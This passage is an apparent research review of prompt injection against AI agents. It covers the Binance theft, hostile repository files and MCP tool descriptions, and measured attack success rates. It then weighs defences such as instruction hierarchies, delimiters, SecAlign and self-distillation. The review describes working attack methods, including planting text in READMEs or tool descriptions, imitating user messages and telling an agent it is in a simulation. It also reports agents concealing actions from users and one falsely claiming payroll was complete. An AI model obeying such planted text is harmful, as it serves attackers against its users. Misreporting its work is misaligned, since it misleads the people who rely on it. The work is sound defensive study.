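- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. They drained five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes and then moved on to others.

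By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, though North Korea denied this.

Constantin doesn't explain how the attackers got the AI tool to work for them, so the theft isn't a proven case of prompt injection. The attackers may simply have given the tool orders from an employee's computer. In that case the tool could have correctly followed its rules about whom to obey, because the requests would have come from a machine with an employee's access, which is the situation zero trust is designed for.

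In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, says that only the use of the victim's AI was new. The attackers also relied on a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said. The AI tool had helped the attackers approach the wallet service, but the incident report gives little reason to think that AI determined the size of the loss. That depended on what a script with stolen credentials could do to the service.

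### What gets into a sandbox

Segal advises running unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. If the engineer had opened the coding test in one with no access to his work accounts, the malware could have stolen little. This is also the main argument for giving an AI agent a sandbox.

A sealed sandbox contains only what its owner puts there, but strangers may have written it. A coding agent typically starts with a repository, which may include code and documentation from hundreds of contributors. It may also install packages that other people have published, each of which can install more. The owner may have chosen the repository carefully without reading any of the code, documentation or packages.

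Some files influence a coding agent as soon as it opens a project. Check Point Research found that an attacker could place a settings file in a repository and make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run a command before the developer had seen the file. A second flaw let an attacker route the developer's session through a hostile server and collect access keys. Patches have fixed both flaws, but Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot also load project files automatically.

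Criminals have used similar routes. GlassWorm, a self-spreading program, used invisible characters to hide in extensions for programming tools. It copied itself into packages in more than 150 repositories, targeting software for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.

Text also gets in through permitted network addresses, and permission for an address usually covers everything that strangers publish there. A coding agent that can look up documentation might find a page like the one for the fake Python library. If its owner allowed access only to GitHub, the agent couldn't open the attacker's website, but it could still read the attacker's GitHub repository that linked to it.

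Check Point found security flaws in 40% of 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. It also searched about 46,500 published packages and found that 428 accidentally included a private Claude Code settings file. About one in 13 of those files contained working credentials. These figures don't measure how many packages or repositories contain text written to hijack an agent, so p for a sandbox remains unmeasured.

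Even without an estimate of p, the owner can reduce L by keeping passwords and access keys out of the sandbox, blocking its network connection or limiting it to a few addresses, and deleting the sandbox after each task. If an injection then makes the agent erase every file, the owner loses a copy and some computing time.

The agent's work still has to leave the sandbox to be useful. A hijacked coding agent could hide a flaw in a program that the company might later run with access to customer data. The sandbox delays any harm until someone accepts the code, which gives a reviewer a chance to find the flaw. The accounts assistant has no such delay, because a payment takes effect as soon as the bank processes it.

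### The three environments compared

The only measured frequency in the table below comes from public web pages. It includes pranks and protective notices as well as attacks, and there is no reliable separate rate for pages that try to take money.

| Environment | Who can write to the inputs | Typical attack | Measured frequency | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The people who set up the task, and the authors of any code or pages they let in | A hostile settings file, package or documentation page | **No measurement** | Theft of any keys left inside, or a hidden flaw in code that someone later runs elsewhere |
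| Company network | Staff, outsiders who use mailboxes and forms, and any intruder | Instructions in an email or form that an agent reads alongside private data | **No measurement** | Theft on the scale of Binance's $6.3 billion, where an AI tool was one step in a longer attack |
| Open web | Anyone who can publish a page or post a comment | Mostly disruption; occasionally a false recommendation or a demand for payment | About 1 page in 124,000 in October 2025, a lower bound (Khodayari and colleagues); **no measurement** for payment fraud | Everything the agent can spend, delete or reveal; known demands range from about $3 to $5,000 |

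## How often are current agents hijacked, and through which inputs?

The expected-loss rule also requires s, the chance that a hostile input hijacks the agent. Researchers can measure s more directly than p, because they can write the hostile text themselves and count how often an agent follows it. But s depends heavily on the attacker. In one set of tests, every standard attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed, but a third of the attacks from a small model trained to write them succeeded.

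### How researchers test agents

The usual test set-up comes from AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024), which simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat system, a bank and a travel service. In each trial, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and one of the tool results the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction, for example to transfer money or forward a security code. Software then checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

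The attack may be fixed or adaptive. In a test with fixed attacks, every model reads the same prepared texts. Such a test is easy to run and makes models easy to compare, but developers can train their models to resist well-known attacks. An adaptive attacker rewrites the text until it works. Anthropic warns in the Claude Opus 5 system card (its report on tests run before the model's release) that fixed attacks can give a false sense of security.

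The number of attempts matters too, and researchers account for it in different ways. Suppose an attacker makes 200 attempts at each of ten scenarios and succeeds 20 times, always in the same scenario. The attack success rate is 1% if researchers count successful attempts, but 10% if they count scenarios with at least one success.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to hijack agents. The AI security company Gray Swan ran it over three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

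In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controlled the text of a marketing message in the inbox and wanted the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user would miss the deadline.

In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as successful. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer hid this from the user. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

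Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound for attacks that have a single turn to work, because participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked for the developers' filters to be switched off. But the requirement to hide the attack lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also passed the second check. The company may still lose the money if the accounts assistant pays a fraudster and truthfully reports the payment.

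The organisers also compared three types of agent. Tool-use agents called tools for email, shopping or banking; coding agents worked in software repositories; and computer-use agents looked at screenshots and controlled a mouse and keyboard.

| Type of agent | Scenarios | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

This doesn't prove that coding agents are safer. The coding scenarios used transcripts from real coding tools, while a language model simulated some of the tool-use results. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the real transcripts may have looked more like the models' safety training data. The most vulnerable setting also varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was weakest in computer use, where 16.2% of attack attempts succeeded, compared with 8.9% in tool use.

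The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker who finds a way past the most resistant model can therefore probably use it on others. One participant's attack, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation under the attacker's control, worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

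All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the competition is weak evidence of the exact rates for current models. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

### The same text in 36 places

Participants in the competition could change what they wrote but not where it appeared. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the hostile text the same and varied its location. They used 30 long tasks covering coding, everyday tool use (based on AgentDojo), and office workflows involving GitHub, Slack, a company wiki and an issue tracker. Across these tasks, they tested 24 attacker goals and 36 surfaces (places such as a file, a calendar entry or a product review), putting the text at the start,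 middle or end of each surface.

An attack can fail simply because the agent never opens the file that contains it. Guo and colleagues therefore report a conditional attack success rate, which counts only the trials in which the agent read the hostile text. The two rates are related as follows:

overall success rate = chance that the agent reads the text × conditional success rate

Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the main README and TODO files in under 5% of its coding runs. Even if it obeyed every instruction it found there, an attacker who planted one would succeed less than 5% of the time. The expected-loss rule compares reading a page with ignoring it, so it requires the conditional rate, which is how often the agent obeys a planted instruction once it has read it.

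In the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 obeyed the hostile text 2.6 times as often when it was in a README file (a project's introduction) or a TODO file (its list of remaining work) as when it was in a code or data file. The table shows the conditional success rates of attacks on GPT-5.4 for four of the seven attacker goals.

| Location of the text | List all the project's files | Write an insecure database query | Copy the system's account file | Delete the account file |
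|---|---|---|---|---|
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO | 61% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 0% |

Guo and colleagues call this pattern the trust region effect, because the agent behaves as if it trusted some regions of its environment more than others. But the attacker's goal mattered at least as much as the location. The 2.6-fold difference came almost entirely from the first two goals in the table, which could pass for normal programming work. For the other five goals, the average rate was about 2% in documentation and 3% in code and data files.

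Injections succeeded most often at the end of a surface in all three areas, perhaps because the text was then closer to the agent's next action. With GPT-4o, the success rate in the tool-use tasks rose from 39.5% at the start to 51.2% at the end. With GPT-5.4 in coding, it barely rose, from 12.6% to 13.0%.

The order in which the agent read the surfaces seemed to matter less. Guo and colleagues tested all 24 possible orders in one office task, over 1,440 runs. The conditional rate varied between 3.5% and 6.8% depending on when the agent read the hostile surface, with no steady trend. Shorter tasks were riskier. In coding, the rate was 23.8% for single tasks and 10.7% for combinations of four or five.

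The most trusted surfaces also varied between models. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o was most likely to follow instructions in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more easily hijacked through shared documents and calendar entries. Knowing which surfaces a model trusts helps an attacker. When Guo and colleagues moved a standard attack on GPT-4o from a random surface to the one that had worked best in other tasks, its success rate rose from 38.8% to 77.1%.

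The differences between models were even larger. The table shows each model's conditional rate across all surfaces in an area. GPT-4o was tested only on the tool-use tasks.

| Model | Coding | Office workflows | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
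| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 43.6% |

Most of the recent models were almost never hijacked in the tasks based on AgentDojo, but several were hijacked much more often in the newer coding and office tasks. GPT-5-mini was never hijacked in the AgentDojo tasks but was hijacked about a fifth of the time elsewhere. A good score on a familiar benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in other environments.

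When an attack failed, the agent usually ignored it rather than explicitly rejecting it. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.4 ignored 66.8% of the failed injections and rejected 33.2%. GPT-4o ignored 81.3% and rejected 0.7%. In the remaining 18%, it tried to obey but failed to achieve the attacker's goal.

Ignoring a hostile instruction protects the user just as well as refusing it and doesn't interrupt the user's task, but it gives no warning of the attack. A company that counted only the attacks its agent reported would have missed two thirds of the failed attacks on GPT-5.4, and so would underestimate p.

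### Developers' own figures

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports results for several types of agent. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking, which lets it write out its reasoning before acting. The safeguards in the last column are probes that check tool results for likely injections before the model acts on them.

| Test of Opus 5 | Attempts allowed | Without safeguards | With probes |
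|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | 1 | 0.2% chance of success | – |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | 15 | 2.0% chance of at least one success | – |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |

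The benchmark is Gray Swan's follow-up to its competition. It contains 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models, that participants found in a new set of scenarios. The coding and computer-use tests instead use Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from earlier attempts.

Hijacking attempts succeeded at similar rates in coding and computer use, but the successes were distributed very differently. In coding, they were spread over a third of the scenarios. In computer use, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. No attempt succeeded in the other 13. A company can't tell from the average whether its own use of the agent resembles the weak scenario or the strong ones.

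Opus 5 was much more resistant than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of its coding attempts and 7.14% of its computer-use attempts against Opus 4.8. The probes usually helped, but less consistently than the Opus 5 figures suggest. With Claude Mythos 5, they reduced the success rate of coding attempts only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11.

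Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in 129 browser environments that it had kept out of the model's training. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of them, citing the system card. Anthropic ran the test both without safeguards and with auto mode, which combines the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. It chose the environments so that the agent would always see the attack, so the result measures how often attacks succeed once the agent has seen them.

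Attacks succeeded in none of the 129 environments, which is a strong result. But even if these were a random sample of the environments an agent would encounter, the true share of vulnerable ones could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The result also applies only to browsing, and the same model had failures in coding and computer use.

Anthropic has released several models since then. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from early September, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on the Gray Swan benchmark. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November, so the table no longer covers Anthropic's best model.

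### Do near-zero rates hold against new attackers?

The low figures describe resistance to particular attackers. Guo and colleagues built a new one by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write injections and choose where to put them, rewarding it when GPT-4o obeyed. It succeeded against GPT-5.4, which it had never encountered in training, in 33.3% of 30 test cases. Three standard attacks failed every time, even when placed in the same locations. The trained model had learned to make its text look like a message from the user.

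With the previous section's p of 0.000008 for web pages and L = $1,000,000, the expected loss per page is about 2 cents at GPT-5.4's rate of 0.3% for the fixed text in the tool-use tasks, and about $2.70 at a rate of 33.3%. The lower figure may be realistic for most of the web today, since the injections researchers have found there are mostly crude. But an attacker targeting a particular company's mailbox has a reason to train a better one.

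Thirty cases are too few for a precise estimate, and Guo and colleagues didn't test the trained attacker on newer models. Anthropic's results suggest that newer models would resist it better, since Opus 5 resisted more than 99% of Shade's attempts. However, for the coding test, Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios but against older models, so it hadn't learned from Opus 5's mistakes.

Anthropic says that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attacks, so people may also find attacks that automated systems miss. When Anthropic published the Opus 5 system card, it was still preparing the bug bounty that would pay outsiders to attack that model directly. In the Gray Swan competition, successes against each model grew roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

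Anthropic's older results are another reason for caution. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test in February 2026. A few months later, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of its coding attempts against the newer Opus 4.8. The published figures don't show whether the newer model was easier to hijack or the test had become harder. VentureBeat also reports that a single attempt against Opus 4.6 in computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, while attackers who could make 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

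Repeating an attack doesn't always help as much as it would if the attempts were independent. On the Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, succeeded 3.1% of the time. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would give the attacker about a 38% chance of succeeding at least once, but the measured figure was 20%, probably because some scenarios were much harder than others. A company whose agent resembles an easy scenario would face a higher risk than the 20% average.

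### Why models can't be compared across system cards

The attack success rate against Opus 5 is 0.2%, 2% or 33% (13 of 40 coding scenarios), depending on which measure in the table is used. If a rival developer reported 1%, readers couldn't tell which model was more resistant without knowing what the 1% referred to.

Tests may also change while keeping the same name. The Gray Swan benchmark had 28 scenarios in the Opus 5 card and 37 in the Fable 5.1 card. In a separate test of malicious user requests, Opus 5's refusal rate was 89.0% in its own card and 83.6% in the Fable 5.1 card. Anthropic attributes the difference to updates to the test.

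An injection test may cover more than one model. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 include its fallback, in which a filter can pass a request to Opus 4.8. This is closer to what users experience, but the results combine both models, and Opus 4.8 was far easier to hijack than Opus 5.

A comparison within a single test is more reliable. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards. It ran the others through their public services, which may have had some, so safeguards wouldn't explain Opus 5's lead. Anthropic cautions against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the other models, because participants had developed some of the attacks against it.

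Even so, the ranking depends on the attacks. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in coding and slightly better in office workflows. Attack success rates were close to zero for both models, so the fixed attack text was too weak to show a clear difference between them. A company choosing between models would learn more by running the same attacks on both in a copy of its own system.

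### Does an agent's trust match the danger?

Ideally, an agent would be hardest to hijack through the inputs that strangers can most easily write to. Guo and colleagues' results don't consistently follow this pattern. Anyone can send an email, publish a web page or post a review, but GPT-4o followed hostile text in emails 19% to 36% of the time, compared with 55% to 64% for web pages and reviews.

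The agent seems to treat documentation and code differently because of what each is normally for. Who wrote them has little to do with it, since someone who can change a project's README can often change its data files too. Documentation often contains legitimate instructions, such as how to install the software, but installation rarely requires listing every file on the computer.

This is a particular problem when the agent's task is to judge whether something is safe. The AI Now Institute warns that people who use agents to check third-party code for security problems may expose themselves to prompt injections in that code. The agent has to read the suspicious files to check them, and the README is often a natural place to start.

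In the office workflows, GPT-5.4 was more likely to obey a GitHub comment or Slack message than a page in the company wiki or an entry in the issue tracker. A company with public repositories would want the opposite, because strangers can often comment there but can't edit the wiki. The differences were small, and some could be due to chance. In the 1,440-run experiment, the rates were 6.9% for Slack, 5.8% for GitHub, 4.1% for the wiki and 1.4% for the issue tracker.

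The clearest mismatch involves tool descriptions, which tell an agent what each tool does. Guo and colleagues added the hostile text to one of these descriptions in the coding tasks, and GPT-5.4 obeyed it at least 67% of the time for six of the seven attacker goals. It deleted the system's account file, which it had never done when the text was in a project file. This trust may be reasonable if the developer writes all the descriptions. But when a user connects a tool from an outside MCP server, a stranger writes the description, and the agent may give it almost as much authority as the user's request. A company should check these descriptions before it connects a server and again whenever they change.

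## Can a model be trained to rank its sources?

Developers can try to correct these mismatches by training a model to give some sources more authority than others. The usual scheme is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024. Each instruction's privilege depends on its source, and when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher privilege. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages, which outrank text from tools. If the accounts assistant's developer allows payments only to registered suppliers, neither the employee nor an email can override that limit.

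Training a model to rank its sources is appealing partly because one training goal covers several problems. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats prompt injection, system prompt theft and jailbreaks (requests designed to get around a model's safety rules) as failures of the same hierarchy whenever they lead a model to act against a higher-privilege instruction.

But the hierarchy is coarse. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn fewer than five fixed levels, and it is unclear whether they can generalise to more. The accounts assistant receives the ledger, the mailbox and the supplier's website through tools, so all three have the same rank, even though strangers can write to the mailbox and the website but not to the ledger. The hierarchy also applies only when instructions conflict, and an email that asks for one extra step may not obviously conflict with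 anything the employee said.

### OpenAI's rule for tool outputs

OpenAI (2025) sets out a more detailed version in the October 2025 text of its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. A developer or user can delegate authority to them, explicitly or implicitly.

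Delegation can be explicit, as in the instruction "follow the steps on this page", or implicit in the task. If a user asks a coding assistant to add a feature, OpenAI expects it to follow the project's README file and relevant code comments, because the user presumably wants that. This may partly explain why GPT-5.4 so often obeyed hostile text in README files in Guo and colleagues' tests.

For instructions that arrive through a tool, the Spec recommends one of four responses:

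- Ignore the instruction if it is clearly unrelated to the task.
- Follow it if the user clearly intended this and the risk is low.
- Ask the user if the instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects.
- Otherwise, make a best guess and point out the assumption prominently in the final answer.

An invoice in the accounts assistant's mailbox would usually call for the second response, while a message asking the assistant to replace a supplier's bank details would call for the third.

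Even when a user explicitly tells an assistant to follow instructions from another source, the assistant shouldn't follow all of them automatically. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has edited the page to include directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The assistant should notice that an IT department is unlikely to want this, and check with the user before changing anything.

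The rule was once stricter. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to ignore instructions in tool outputs unless a higher-level instruction "explicitly" delegated authority to them. The October version dropped "explicitly". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further updates in December 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries don't mention a change to this rule.

The looser rule makes agents more useful but requires more judgement from the model, which has to infer what the user would have wanted from text that an attacker may have written. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target. The company's production models don't yet fully follow it, and OpenAI says no training process can cover every situation.

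### Marking untrusted text

The easiest way to help a model rank its sources is to mark untrusted text, which requires no training. Dhouib and colleagues tested a version in which the developer adds a sentence to the system prompt explaining that tool outputs will appear between two special markers and that the model must not follow instructions inside them. The software then puts the markers around every tool result. Another method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after each tool result, so that the request is the last thing the model reads before acting.

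Neither delimiters nor sandwiching worked well. Attacks on Google's Gemma-4-12B succeeded in 39.5% of attacked AgentDojo trials with no defence, 43.9% with delimiters and 34.1% with sandwiching. Sandwiching also cut Gemma's score on an attack-free benchmark of ordinary tool use from 57% to 33%.

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) reports a larger benefit. In its tests, attack success rates were above 20% without a defence and stayed above 10% with either method. Benign utility rose by 10% to 13% for two models and fell by 3% to 7% for a third, so a developer would have to test the effect on each model.

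These results fit Ye and colleagues' finding that style outweighs role tags. A model that has never learned to follow the tags is unlikely to treat the text between them differently.

### Preference training

SecAlign, a method by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, trains a model to respect the boundary. An improved version, SecAlign++, works as follows:

1. Take an ordinary request with some accompanying text, and insert a second, unrelated instruction at the beginning or end of the text.
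2. Put the text in a dedicated role for untrusted content.
3. Have the original model answer the real request alone. This is the preferred answer.
4. Have it answer the inserted instruction alone. This is the rejected answer.
5. Show the model the request and the altered text together, and train it to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, which increases this margin:

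margin = log(new chance of preferred answer / old chance) − log(new chance of rejected answer / old chance)

The "old" chances come from the model before training. The margin depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can grow even if the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's chance falls more. The training can therefore make a model resist injections while changing how it behaves when there are none.

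One such change is that a model may start to ignore text it should have used. If a user asks for a translation of an email that contains an instruction, a good translator translates the instruction too, rather than obeying it or leaving it out. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tested four defences on cases where a model could obey an embedded instruction, ignore it or process it as part of the text. All four made models obey the instructions less often and ignore them more often.

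The size of this side effect varied greatly. On Llama 3.1 8B, SecAlign and a rival defence, DefensiveTokens, both reduced the share of instructions the model obeyed to 3% or less, so a test that measured only attack success would have rated them about equally. But SecAlign increased how often the model processed the text correctly by 16.8 percentage points, while DefensiveTokens reduced it by 12.5 points and made the model ignore the text 46 points more often.

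### Self-distillation

Dhouib and colleagues' method, RAISED, tries to avoid these changes by using the original model's behaviour as the target. To create the training material, a frozen copy of the model generates a small simulated environment with three to six tools, a user request and a program that checks whether the request was fulfilled. The copy then attempts the task, and the researchers keep only successful attempts. Finally, it acts as the attacker and writes injections for some of the tool results, without access to the user's request. The process repeats until there are 10,000 successful attempts for each model.

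A second copy, the student, then trains on these attempts. For each token, it learns to minimise

D(q, p)

Here q is the frozen model's probability distribution for the next token when it reads the clean text, and p is the student's distribution for the same token when it reads either the clean text or the version with injections. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The student therefore learns to act as if the injection weren't there, while still using the rest of the tool result.

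In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Gemma in different ways on the same 5,000 attempts and compared the resulting models with the original on ordinary questions. The divergence from the original was 0.001 after self-distillation and 0.029 after preference training. The self-distilled model and the original agreed on the most likely next token 99.3% of the time.

The main tests used Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. Some tool results in AgentDyn contain legitimate instructions that the agent has to follow. The attack success rates below are shares of attacked trials.

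| Model and benchmark | Measure | No defence | SecAlign++ | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, AgentDojo | Attack success | 39.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| | Benign utility | 84.5% | 77.3% | 83.5% |
| Gemma, AgentDyn | Attack success | 53.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| | Benign utility | 61.7% | 45.6% | 60.0% |
| Nemotron, AgentDojo | Attack success | 11.7% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| | Benign utility | 48.5% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
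| Nemotron, AgentDyn | Attack success | 17.6% | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| | Benign utility | 25.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% |

RAISED also helped Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which was already fairly resistant. It cut attack success from 5.8% to 0.9% on AgentDojo and from 4.2% to 0.1% on AgentDyn.

The comparison with SecAlign++ isn't entirely even. Dhouib and colleagues trained SecAlign++ on about 5,000 single-turn examples without tool calls, whereas the original recipe makes several passes over 51,000 examples. They chose the shorter training because longer training, although it reduced attack success further, did more damage to the models' other abilities. When they gave both methods the same agent data, self-distillation still preserved more utility at similar levels of security.

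### Agents that distrust their tools

Most training against injections repeatedly discourages a model from following directions in tool results and gives it much less practice at following legitimate ones. A model can learn the shortcut of never acting on any directions in tool results. The agent that asked its user for a verification code it could have fetched itself apparently learned this shortcut.

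Dhouib and colleagues collected 11 tasks, seven for Gemma and four for Nemotron, in which a tool result tells the agent what it has to do next. The original models and those trained with RAISED completed all 11. The SecAlign++ models left six unfinished. Models trained only to imitate fixed answers completed none and sometimes claimed to have succeeded. In one task, the payroll tool required the agent to validate the timesheets first. The imitation-trained Nemotron skipped this and reported that payroll was complete.

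The researchers picked these tasks to illustrate the problem, so six out of 11 isn't an estimate of how often it occurs. But Gemma's benign utility on AgentDyn fell from 61.7% to 45.6% with SecAlign++, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to a few odd cases. For the accounts assistant, a false report that payroll is complete could cost more than a small fraud.

### Adaptive attackers

Dhouib and colleagues used only fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, some based on prompts and some on training, against attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were close to zero for most of the 12 defences.

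Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each successful attack, have since produced similar results against defences that don't change the model. *PISmith* (2026) tested one such attacker against prompted defences and filters on 13 benchmarks. The defences that preserved utility were easy to break, and those that held up better greatly reduced utility.

Training seems to work better, though not reliably. *PIArena* (2026) tested SecAlign++ with three attacks on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers. Two succeeded 1% of the time. The third succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 99% against the undefended model. This third attack also reduced the defended model's utility to zero, so the user didn't get a correct answer even when the attacker didn't achieve their goal.

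SecAlign did worse in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which compared defences on existing test cases and on newly generated ones. No attack succeeded in the existing cases, even without a defence. In the new ones, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against both the undefended agent and a 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests there were only about 40 new cases. With so few, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit from SecAlign.

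A developer can also train a model directly against attackers. *SecPO* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B this way, which reduced attack success about tenfold and meant that each remaining success took an adaptive attacker more effort. The attacks that still succeeded resembled social engineering. In one, the user asked the agent to repair a programming environment, and the project's README listed an unrelated piece of insecure code as a further requirement. The agent repaired the environment and wrote the insecure code.

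In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on the SecPO model on one benchmark, the model also completed the user's task. These cases are hard for an instruction hierarchy because the attacker's extra step doesn't contradict the user's request. They are also hard to notice because the user gets the expected result.

The number of attempts matters in these tests too. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) hid secrets in models' prompts and let an adaptive attacker try to extract them. Tests with fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can greatly overestimate a defence, according to the paper. Every defence that relied on the model eventually leaked, while an external filter on the model's output prevented all leaks in 15,000 attacks. Hidden secrets are an easy case for such a filter, however, because the developer knows exactly which text to look for, whereas no simple filter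 can recognise a fraudulent invoice.

### Telling a model where it is

A developer could also state in the system prompt whether the agent is on the open web or in a sealed sandbox. OpenAI's Model Spec recommends that developers describe how trustworthy each tool is, and expects a model to behave differently in a terminal on the user's own computer than in a disposable sandbox. It also ranks sources within an environment. An instruction file in the project's current folder is likely to be more trustworthy than a stray file in a downloads folder, and a model shouldn't trust a random web page at all.

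Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests whether this works for prompt injection. Such an experiment would require giving an agent the same tasks and hostile text, changing only the system prompt's description of the environment, and measuring both attack success and utility.

Some studies come close to the missing experiment. *Mind the GAP* (2026) used a suitable design for a different question. It ran every scenario with the same system prompt and one of three endings: a neutral one, one that told the model to check that each action was authorised, and one that encouraged it to use its tools freely. Replacing those endings with descriptions of a sandbox, a company network and the open web would produce the missing experiment. *INFUSE* (2026) includes a delimiter defence that labels each tool result with its type of source, such as a file, when this is known. But the warning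 that accompanies the label is always the same, so the model gets no instruction to trust some types of source more than others.

A model may also disbelieve what the system prompt says about its environment. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) measured the probability that models assigned to being tested. When the system prompt said that they were talking to real users, the probability was still between 15% and 55%. It was 13% to 27% higher when the rest of the text was in the style of an AI researcher than when it was ordinary text. The experiment did not test hijacking, but it suggests that models weigh the system prompt against other clues, some of which an attacker could supply.

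If a model did become less careful in a sandbox, attackers would have a reason to persuade it that it was in one. In the Gray Swan competition, the attack that presented the agent's situation as a simulation worked on nine models. The Model Spec partly addresses this by stating that a model should assume its actions have real effects unless explicitly told otherwise, even if it thinks it is probably in a simulation. A system prompt has the authority to give that instruction, unlike a web page. The developer would then have to keep the prompt's description of the environment accurate, for example by changing it when someone gives the sandbox an internet connection.

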